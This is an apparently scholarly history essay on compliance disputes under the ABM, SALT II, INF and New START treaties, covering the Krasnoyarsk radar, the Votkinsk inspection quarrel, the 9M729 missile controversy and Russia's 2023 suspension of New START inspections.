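American officials disagreed about the radar's significance. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that the Defense Department saw it as a possible early step towards a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials emphasised its use for early warning. Both could call it a violation, because the treaty limited where such radars could be built, whether or not a nationwide defence followed.

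### Public reports and counter-charges

On 23 January 1984, President Reagan sent Congress a report it had requested on Soviet noncompliance. In his covering letter, he announced "violations and probable violations" in seven matters (White House, 1984). On 2 February, a British minister told Parliament that Moscow had answered the report with a diplomatic note alleging American noncompliance (Hansard, 1984). Another US report in December 1985 listed nine matters.

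Public charges made compromise harder, because a government that changed its conduct would appear to confirm them. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that public allegations made it harder for the SCC to hold useful discussions, and that the first Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission's role. Pike, who reviewed five of the seven charges for the Federation of American Scientists in 1984, thought that negotiators could still resolve all of them. The administration maintained that it had tried, and in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan cited extensive exchanges in the commission and personal appeals to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at two summits.

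Private talks alone might not have settled the Krasnoyarsk case. The radar was the size of a tall building and could not be moved, and no change in how the Soviet Union used it would have satisfied the Americans. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon an expensive project, which would have been hard to explain if the radar was really for tracking satellites, as the Soviets claimed.

Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that Soviet officials instead objected to two new American early-warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which could cover much of the continental United States. The charge was weak because both radars were near the country's edge, as the treaty required.

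The Soviet complaint about the radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain was more substantial. The treaty allowed early-warning radars deployed "in the future" only on the periphery of a country's own territory, and neither site was on American territory. The United States replied that it was only modernising existing warning stations. Those stations were lawful because they predated the treaty, but the treaty did not say whether a far more capable replacement counted as a new deployment. Its modernisation clause covered ABM systems and their components, and did not mention early-warning radars. The two governments agreed on what was being built and where, so better satellites could not have settled the dispute.

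Soviet officials knew their own case was weak. Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, acknowledged in an internal note that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inland. Yet in November 1987, six senior officials still proposed to bargain with it. In *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues (1987) suggested mothballing the radar if the Americans mothballed theirs at Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, they would dismantle its equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

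### From denial to dismantling

In September 1987, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission for members of the United States Congress, an American scientist and journalists to visit the unfinished station. They took more than 1,000 photographs. The following month, Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted on dismantling the station (Hoffman 2010, *The Glasnost tours*).

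The Soviet Union then reduced its demands in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported an offer in July 1988 to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to keep the treaty for nine or ten more years. The Soviet spokesman no longer mentioned Thule or Fylingdales, but still denied any violation. That year Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also discussed ways to make the decision easier. According to a memo the State Department later published, one option was for the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar and perhaps build a space facility on the site.

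In September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that on 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" and that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts that explanation, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 bargaining memo. Still, the admission meant that both governments now publicly agreed on what had happened, as contrition requires. A senior American official called it "encouraging" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that workers had begun taking the station apart by late May 1990. The United States kept its radars at Thule and Fylingdales.

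The American response had been firm but had stayed within the treaty. Washington did not suspend its obligations or build an illegal radar of its own, but it made clear that the Soviet radar stood in the way of a new treaty cutting strategic weapons. Because Gorbachev wanted that treaty, withholding it gave Moscow a reason to comply, and doing so violated no existing agreement.

### How SALT II restraint ended

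SALT II never had the ABM Treaty's legal standing. It capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and no more than 1,320 of these could carry multiple independently aimed warheads or, in the case of bombers, long-range cruise missiles. Presidents Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the Senate never approved it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that Carter and then Reagan still agreed to observe it if the Soviet Union did, and that Brezhnev made a similar statement.

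The Reagan administration's main charges concerned a new missile and secret test data. SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its new type and called the SS-25 a modernised version of an older missile, but the United States counted the SS-25 as a second new type. Settling the dispute required comparing the SS-25's weight and payload with the older missile's, and the Soviet Union had the best data on both missiles.

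The other charge was that Soviet engineers were encrypting the signals their missiles sent during tests. SALT II forbade this only when it impeded verification, so the parties could argue about each test. At the 1979 hearing, Graybeal had praised similarly general wording on concealment because it let the United States challenge a wide range of conduct. Such wording also made it easier for the Soviet Union to deny that it had done anything wrong.

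In June 1985 Reagan decided to go "an extra mile" and keep observing the SALT II limits, even though the treaty would have expired at the end of that year. On 27 May 1986, in his *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1986), he recalled that American restraint had always required reciprocity and announced that the United States would now plan its forces according to the Soviet threat instead of the SALT limits. For the moment it would stay within the limits by dismantling two submarines. This was a small sacrifice, because the submarines' reactors were exhausted and officials did not think them worth refurbishing (Los Angeles Times, 1986). A White House official described the new policy as "tit for tat".

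The alleged violations do not seem to have been the only reason for the decision, although the administration may well have believed them. Reagan also called the treaty flawed and noted that the Senate had never ratified it. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 227*, he complained that the Soviet Union was still improving its forces and had not followed up on a summit commitment to seek deep cuts. Neither was necessarily a breach of SALT II, which left both sides room to modernise.

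The order of events supports the same conclusion. A White House memo from that spring, also in the State Department's records, describes a tentative plan to exceed the 1,320 limit in November. Djerejian (1986) confirmed in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian* that the administration offered a special session of the SCC only in July, to answer Soviet questions about a decision it had already announced. In late November the United States exceeded the limit by equipping another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union condemned the step but said in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being.

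### Why the ABM Treaty lasted longer

The ABM Treaty was harder to abandon than SALT II, partly because of its legal status. Reagan could end SALT II restraint with a statement because it depended on a political promise that he himself had renewed. The ABM Treaty was in force with no expiry date, and its withdrawal clause, which was typical of arms control treaties, required six months' notice.

But the United States had a legal way out. In August 1988 its delegation to a review of the treaty called the limits on radars "essential provisions", in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). That wording is close to the definition of a material breach. The delegation also had instructions to reserve American rights, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. The United States thus kept the option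 open, but did not use it.

Strategic interest explains more of this. In the 1980s the United States had no nationwide missile defence ready to deploy, so leaving the ABM Treaty would have brought little immediate benefit. The Soviet Union already had a working system around Moscow, and by 1979 it was developing another that, by American estimates, could be installed at a single site in about six months. SALT II, by contrast, restricted bombers and missiles that the United States was ready to deploy.

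The Soviet leaders also had more to lose if the ABM Treaty collapsed. In March 1983, four months before analysts found the radar, Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, partly in space. Giving up the radar was a small sacrifice for keeping the treaty, which restricted such defences. Podvig points out that only certain American submarine missiles in the Pacific could have exploited the gap in coverage, and that these were unsuited to a disarming first strike.

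Krasnoyarsk was probably more than a pretext for a defence that Reagan already wanted, although the early date of the initiative raises that possibility. The administration named a step that would end the dispute, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted an excuse to leave the treaty, and the treaty survived once the Soviet Union took that step. Still, the radar helped the administration argue for the programme, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted. In 1985 the administration also adopted a "broad" interpretation of the treaty, which would have let it develop and test defences using new technologies such as lasers, even in space.

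Domestic politics reinforced the contrast. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty and resisted the broad interpretation, partly to protect its own role in treaty-making. Podvig credits the Senate more than Soviet protests with preserving the traditional reading. The facts about Krasnoyarsk were clear enough that prominent supporters of arms control, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, publicly called the radar a violation, and they could defend the treaty while demanding that Moscow obey it. The Senate had not approved SALT II, and that treaty's supporters had to argue about payloads and encrypted signals.

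The ABM Treaty's legal protections did not keep the United States from leaving once President George W. Bush wanted to build the missile defences the treaty banned. In December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states" rather than any Russian violation. The United States withdrew in June 2002.

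## The INF Treaty: disputes with inspectors and without them

Under the ABM Treaty and SALT II, each side had to monitor the other from outside, mostly by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, allowed on-site inspections for thirteen years. In that time, the two governments settled a serious dispute at a Soviet missile factory within a month. In 2013, twelve years after the inspections ended, the United States began accusing Russia of testing a banned missile, and the two governments argued about it for six years, until the treaty ended.

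### Inspectors at the factory gate

The treaty banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. Each side had three years to get rid of its stock. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

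The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) gave each side several ways to check the other's compliance. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end, for a maximum of 185 visits a side. They could also live beside one factory in the other country and check what left it. The Americans did this at Votkinsk in central Russia, and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Either side could convene the Special Verification Commission to discuss compliance. Like the ABM Treaty's commission, it had no neutral members and could not impose a ruling.

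The Votkinsk plant still made the SS-25, a lawful intercontinental missile. One of its stages looked from the outside like a stage of the banned SS-20, and both missiles travelled in closed canisters. At missile bases, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team took benchmark readings at a Soviet SS-20 base and a Soviet SS-25 base in the summer of 1989 for later inspectors to compare with their own. But missiles left the factory without warheads, so at Votkinsk the Americans brought in CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar.

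### The quarrel at Votkinsk

A December 1989 memorandum authorised the machine, but Soviet officials still had to agree that it was ready. In late February 1990 they raised objections about the storage of magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. An official history on the Federation of American Scientists website describes what followed.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American inspectors measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while their governments talked. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He ordered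 photographs and asked to see inside the canister, as the treaty allowed, and the Soviets opened it. Two more railcars left that day. Inspectors checked them by hand but could not scan them.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Each government then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing CargoScan's procedures with the people who ran the site. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do, and it was in use by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) remembers the episode as a rare low point in the treaty's operation.

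This dispute was easier than the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar because the Soviet Union did not have to give up an expensive project. The inspectors also made it less dangerous. They had kept the first missile in view for more than a week and had looked inside its canister, so Washington had little reason to suspect that the Soviets were smuggling out SS-20s. The United States could protest about the missing scans and still keep to the treaty.

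### The charge against Russia

The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in May 2001. From then on, each side relied on its own intelligence. The commission did not meet between 2000 and 2016.

American intelligence noticed the first suspicious missile tests in 2008, at Kapustin Yar in south-western Russia. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and told its NATO allies in January 2014. It publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty that July. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a nuclear treaty the Senate approved in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, later testified that analysts had needed several years of tests to work out that the missile was ground-launched. The treaty allowed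 Russia to develop missiles for ships or aircraft.

The public report of July 2014 did not name the missile or cite any evidence. Outside experts guessed at several candidates, including a shorter-range cruise missile and an intercontinental ballistic missile, both of which American officials later ruled out. Russia replied that it had broken no rule, complained that the United States would give no details, and made three accusations of its own. It had already told American diplomats that it had investigated the matter and considered the case closed.

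The United States convened the commission in November 2016, and the two sides made no progress. According to American officials, Russia deployed the missile the next month. In November 2017 the Trump administration published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, and Russia acknowledged for the first time that it existed. At a second meeting of the commission in December, Russia denied that the missile had ever flown farther than the treaty allowed.

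The fullest public account of the evidence is an American statement from late November 2018, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. It describes two sets of tests. Russia first flew the 9M729 "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile ground launcher, although no single flight had done so.

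The alleged trick depended on a treaty exception that let either side test a long-range cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land, provided it did not intend to base the missile on land. If both sets of tests used the same missile, the exception did not apply and the long flights were themselves violations. The treaty also defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out, not the farthest it had flown in a test. Russia could therefore have told the truth about every flight from a mobile launcher and still have violated the treaty.

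### The problem of secret evidence

The whole case depended on the claim that the same missile had flown in both sets of tests. The United States never published the evidence that convinced it. It gave Russia more information than it gave the public, including the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies that built the missile and launcher, and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis. Coats complained that Moscow kept demanding more information to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. He may well have been right, but an innocent government would also have demanded more information.

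According to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018), the two-step test programme helps explain why the Obama administration had not released a "smoking gun" earlier. A satellite photograph of one launch would not have been enough to prove a violation. VOA cited an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces who thought that the American evidence must be indirect and might include detailed blueprints. If Washington did have blueprints, publishing them could have exposed whoever supplied them.

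Secrecy made it harder to persuade allies. In October 2018, more than four years after the United States made its charge public, NATO's secretary general would say only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December, the alliance's foreign ministers said outright that the 9M729 violated the treaty. Coats's disclosures may have helped, but by then Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and the allies also had a political reason to stand together. The Dutch government offered better corroboration, because it said it had confirmed the violation from its own intelligence.

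Stronger public evidence appeared only after the treaty had ended. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. One of these missiles reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters examined pictures of fragments marked 9M729 from a village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory. In February 2026, specialists who studied further images also concluded that they probably showed the missile, The Jerusalem Post reported.

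This is evidence only of how far the missile could fly in 2025, not of what Russia had tested a decade earlier. But Russia said in 2019 that the range was 480 kilometres. That could be true only if Russia later more than doubled the range and kept the missile's name, so it is more likely that the Americans were right.

### A canister on display

On 20 October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian violation and China's freedom to build the banned weapons. On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and said the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. Russia at first refused to let Americans inspect the 9M729, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018).

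Russia changed course on 23 January 2019, when its defence ministry showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and a launch canister at a park outside Moscow. It did not show the missile itself, as The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019) noted. Just over 20 foreign officers came, none from a NATO country. The Americans dismissed the event as public relations and said that a canister could not show how far a missile flies.

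Russia did make some claims that could be checked. In TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky said that the 9M729 was a longer version of the older 9M728, with a heavier warhead and better guidance. He said that the extra weight had cut the range from 490 to 480 kilometres, and that the factory loaded the fuel and troops could not add more. He also said that, apart from intercontinental missiles, every surface-to-surface missile launched at Kapustin Yar between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the treaty's limit.

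In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, Podvig (2019) argued that the United States should now say exactly where this account was wrong. It could do so without revealing its sources, by stating that the last claim was false. Coats had already said that Russia tested the missile from that site to more than 500 kilometres, so the two accounts seemed to contradict each other. Podvig suggested that they might both be true. Russia must have tested the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile, somewhere, but its table of launches left out naval missiles, and Matveyevsky's statement may not have covered them. If Russia had officially listed the long flights of the 9M729 as naval tests, his statement could have been technically correct but misleading. The two governments could have settled this by comparing records of each launch, which was the kind of work the commission existed to do.

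On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Russia's three counter-charges

Russia had accused the United States of violations before 2014, but it pressed those accusations much harder after the United States publicly accused Russia. Even if all of Russia's accusations had been correct, they would not have shown that the 9M729 was legal. They should still be answered separately, because some are weaker than others.

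Russia's weakest accusation concerned the target missiles that the United States fired to test its missile defences. Some used engines from retired Minuteman II missiles, and one, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia said that these targets had "similar characteristics" to banned missiles. But the treaty allowed such boosters for research if they carried other objects being tested, used no stages from banned missiles, and flew from fixed launchers above ground at declared sites. In its statement, Russia did not say which of these conditions the United States had broken. Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, replied in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014), but the booster clause is a better answer than the one he partly relied on, which exempts interceptors rather than their targets.

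Russia's complaint about armed drones had more merit. The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up mainly through aerodynamic lift, and it banned those that delivered weapons from the ground over the forbidden ranges. Read literally, the definition fits some American drones fairly well. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a drone may not count as unmanned because somebody flies it from the ground, which is a strained reading. The American government argued mainly that drones, unlike missiles, return and can fly again. Nothing in the definition excludes vehicles that return, but the treaty measures a cruise missile's range from launch to "the point of impact", which makes little sense for an aircraft that lands. The negotiators almost certainly did not mean to ban drones, and nobody disputed what the drones could do, so an agreed statement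 on what the definition meant would have been enough to end the disagreement.

The third charge was the most serious. The United States had built a missile defence site in Romania, which opened in 2016, and planned another in Poland. These sites, called Aegis Ashore, fire interceptors from a version of the Mk 41, a launcher that the US Navy also uses for Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that a Mk 41 on land was therefore a launcher for banned missiles.

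The treaty banned any launcher that had contained, launched or been tested with a ground-launched missile of forbidden range, and every other launcher of the same type. A Tomahawk fired from a ship was not ground-launched, and no Mk 41 had fired one from land, so on that reading Aegis Ashore was legal. But the definitions are circular, as the Congressional Research Service acknowledges, because a missile became ground-launched only when it was launched from the ground. A country could in principle have installed launchers ready to fire banned missiles and still technically complied, as long as it never loaded or tested them with such missiles.

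The United States replied that the land version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed for Tomahawks. Russia could not check this from outside, so on this issue the United States was asking Russia to take its word. Earlier arms control agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty did not require them here.

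### The test of August 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed the type of launcher to Janes.

The test was legal because the treaty no longer applied, and its timing, so soon after the treaty ended, does not show that the United States had been cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* points out that the missile and launcher already existed, and that the Pentagon seemed to have just bolted the launcher to a trailer. But the test showed that a Mk 41 on land could fire a Tomahawk, and that engineers could set this up quickly. If the treaty had still been in force, the test would have made every launcher of that type illegal, and the two governments would have had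 to argue about whether the launchers in Romania were of that type.

The test did not show that the crews in Romania could do the same, because the test launcher presumably had the equipment that Washington said Aegis Ashore lacked. The test therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the American assurance, but it made the assurance harder for Russia to accept.

### Offers to inspect each other's weapons

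Each side had a weapon that the other wanted to examine, so a trade looked possible. In January 2018, an article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia exhibit the 9M729 to American experts. The proposal was modeled on joint measurements made during an earlier dispute about the size of underground nuclear tests. American and Soviet specialists had measured explosions at each other's test sites by recording how quickly the blast crushed a cable. Their results led to new verification measures, and the United States ratified the treaty limiting test sizes in 1990.

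Russia proposed something similar in Geneva on 15 January 2019. Russia would display the missile and show that it could not fly a forbidden distance, and the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and said that Russia must destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, Gottemoeller's successor, said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could travel.

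That objection holds for a brief look at a canister, but it underestimates what a proper examination could show. Russian diagrams had shown almost the same fuel tank and engine in the 9M729 and the older missile. Experts who could measure the tank, weigh the missile and study the engine could have estimated the missile's range fairly well. They would also have needed to choose the missile themselves, at random, from a unit in the field, because Russia could otherwise have built a special one for them to examine.

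Another obstacle was the treaty's rule on types, which made every 9M729 illegal if even one had the forbidden range. The Americans believed they had already observed long flights, so an inspection that found no violation would have contradicted their evidence without refuting it. Only a joint review of those flights could have refuted it, and Coats said Russia refused to answer questions about them.

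An inspection of Aegis Ashore could have confirmed that the Tomahawk equipment was absent that day, but the United States could have installed it a week later. Repeated visits or a permanent, visible change to the launchers would have given Russia more assurance. Even these might have failed if, as the Federation of American Scientists suspects, Putin objected mainly to having missile defences in Europe at all.

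By January 2019, politics was probably a greater obstacle than technology. Trump had announced the withdrawal three months earlier, and The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile* quotes Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying that Washington had called its decision final. Coats had set demanding terms in November. According to SpaceWar, he wanted Russia to admit it had cheated and to eliminate every missile of the type. The Soviet Union had done much the same with its radar in 1989, but only after six years of argument and a change of leader.

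The idea returned in a weaker form after the treaty ended. In October 2020 Putin offered inspections to show that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for visits to the Aegis Ashore sites. The inspections in Kaliningrad would have shown whether the missiles were there but not how far they could fly. In January 2022 the Americans said they were willing to discuss transparency measures, but broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

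Even if the treaty's inspections had continued, they would probably not have caught the 9M729. The treaty exempted research launch sites, including Kapustin Yar, from inspection. The permanent monitors were stationed outside a ballistic missile factory, while a design bureau in Yekaterinburg developed this cruise missile. The old arrangements did provide a group of officials on each side who were used to solving problems together. By the time the commission met in 2016, it had been idle for sixteen years and the missile was about to enter service.

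### Did the accusations end the treaty?

Moscow maintained that the American accusations were a pretext, and that Washington wanted to build new missiles anyway. This claim has some support. China had never joined the treaty and had many missiles of the forbidden ranges, and Trump named it as a reason for leaving. Withdrawal would let the United States base such missiles in Asia. The Obama administration had made the same charge against Russia for more than two years without leaving, so the charge alone did not compel withdrawal. Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage".

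But the order of events suggests that the US accusation was not purely a pretext. For years, the United States seems to have wanted Russia to eliminate its missile more than it wanted missiles of its own. It started work on its own ground-launched missile only in December 2017, more than three years after publicly accusing Russia, and limited that work to research the treaty allowed. It also promised to stop if Russia complied, and specified what Russia had to do.

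Russia had wanted to escape the ban since at least 2007, when its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Moscow wanted to leave so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia, with American support, proposed opening the treaty to every country with the banned missiles, but no other country joined. Russia could have withdrawn on six months' notice. Instead it stayed in and built the missile secretly, and Coats believed its aim was to keep the United States bound by limits that Russia itself was breaking.

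The violation therefore partly explains the US withdrawal and was not just an excuse for it. If Russia had complied, Trump would have had to justify leaving because of China alone, against the wishes of European allies who valued the treaty. His administration would also have had more reason to keep bargaining if China had not been a concern. By 2019 neither government was willing to give up much to save the treaty, so the accusation was enough to end it, though the treaty might have survived if relations had been better.

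### The end of Russia's moratorium

In 2019, Putin offered a replacement for the treaty. Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there, and he invited the United States to make the same commitment. NATO rejected the offer almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia could claim to be keeping its promise only by still classifying the 9M729 as a short-range missile, outside the ban. The new commitment was therefore subject to the same dispute about the missile's range, and it had no inspectors or commission.

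The Americans then developed the Typhon, a mobile launcher that uses a variant of the Mk 41 and can fire Tomahawks. They took it to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025, and had agreed to station it in Germany. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that Ryabkov warned in April 2025 that deployments in Europe and Asia would end the moratorium.

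On 4 August 2025, the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium on deploying short- and intermediate-range missiles. The ministry said that American missiles were on their way to Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, so the conditions for the moratorium "have disappeared" (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short, intermediate-range missiles*). In November 2024, while the moratorium was still officially in force, Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

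## New START: suspending inspections while keeping the limits

The end of the INF Treaty in 2019 left New START as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and in February 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. In response, the United States withheld its own data but kept to the limits too.

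### What the inspectors counted

From February 2018, each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on at most 700 intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. It could have at most 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. Each missile counted as the number of warheads it actually carried, while each bomber counted as one warhead however many weapons it could carry.

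Satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The treaty therefore combined declarations with spot checks, as the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains. Twice a year, each government declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. In between, it notified the other of changes, such as when a missile went into storage and its warheads dropped out of the count. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. If a country hid extra warheads on one missile in ten, a single random check would have a 10 per cent chance of finding them, and ten checks about 65 per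 cent.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission handled questions about how the treaty was working but, like the commissions of the ABM and INF treaties, could not impose a ruling. It had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. One of its routine jobs was to settle the number of test launches, up to five a year, for which each side would share telemetry (the measurements a missile radios back in flight). *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, records 19 meetings of the commission, 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023.

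### From a pandemic pause to a suspension

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections because of COVID-19. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it gave notice of an inspection. Russia announced the same day, in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), that it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection.

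dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures* quotes a clause in the treaty's protocol that let a party exempt "appropriate facilities" in "exceptional cases" and for purposes consistent with the treaty. Washington read this as covering a problem at a particular site, and Russia had named no such problem. The commission was the place to argue about the clause, but Russia postponed a session in Cairo shortly before it was due to open on 29 November. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that the Americans were coming to push for inspections and not to address Russian concerns, DW reported. The State Department later said that every topic Russia had asked for was on the agenda.

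On 31 January 2023 the United States declared Russia in noncompliance for refusing inspections and for failing to hold the postponed session within the 45 days the treaty allowed. It did not accuse Russia of having too many weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes Moscow's reply of 8 February, which affirmed Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the treaty but ruled out any concession until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy towards Russia". President Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. On 28 February he signed it into law, and Russia formally notified the United States.

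Putin stressed that Russia was not withdrawing, which the treaty permitted on three months' notice. The treaty had no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out, so Russia had to rely on general treaty law. Its foreign ministry declared the United States in material breach. It also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances since the signing, arguing that Washington now sought Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and beyond. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and nobody with authority over both governments ruled on the question.

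### Russia's complaints about access and converted launchers

Russia said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, and that resuming inspections would therefore benefit only the Americans. The U.S. State Department answered in *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) that the inspectors had visas, that their aircraft had usable routes, and that they could take commercial flights. Russia could have tested this by announcing an inspection, but it had not announced one since 25 February 2020.

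Russia's complaint about American launchers was older and more technical. To meet the treaty's limits, the United States had altered some B-52H bombers and four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. It said they could no longer use nuclear weapons and stopped counting them. Russia disputed the conversion procedures. In March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the treaty's maximum, so if even one of the converted items still counted, it was over the limit.

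The State Department replied that it had demonstrated the procedures and shown Russia the results, as the treaty required. The two sides had also agreed on extra voluntary measures for the submarine tubes, which Russia had publicly acknowledged. Russia's complaint later gained some support, because the conversions were evidently not permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening the tubes after the treaty expired. But that work could take months or years, so the funding does not show that the tubes could have fired a missile while the treaty was in force. Russian inspectors had the right to look at converted launchers, but Russia gave up that right in practice when it stopped inspecting.

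Neither complaint seems to have been the deciding reason for Russia's suspension. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin's conditions for resuming participation were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that France and Britain join arms control talks. In the speech announcing the suspension, he also objected to admitting American inspectors while, he alleged, the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Issuing visas to inspectors or modifying launch tubes could not have met these demands. By contrast, Russia could have resolved the American accusation within the treaty by admitting inspectors and attending a meeting.

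### What each side stopped and kept

The United States could have treated Russia's suspension as a material breach and suspended the whole treaty, as it had with the INF Treaty four years earlier. Instead, it took countermeasures that restricted only information sharing and access.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Offered to host them until 1 June 2023, then revoked inspectors' visas and flight clearances |
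| Commission meetings | Refused from November 2022 | Kept asking for them |
| Twice-yearly data | Stopped in 2023 | Withheld from 30 March 2023, but published its totals that May |
| Notices of weapons' movements and status | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Refused to discuss it | Withheld from 1 June 2023 |
| Notices of missile launches, under a separate 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |
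| Limits on warheads and launchers | Promised to keep | Kept |

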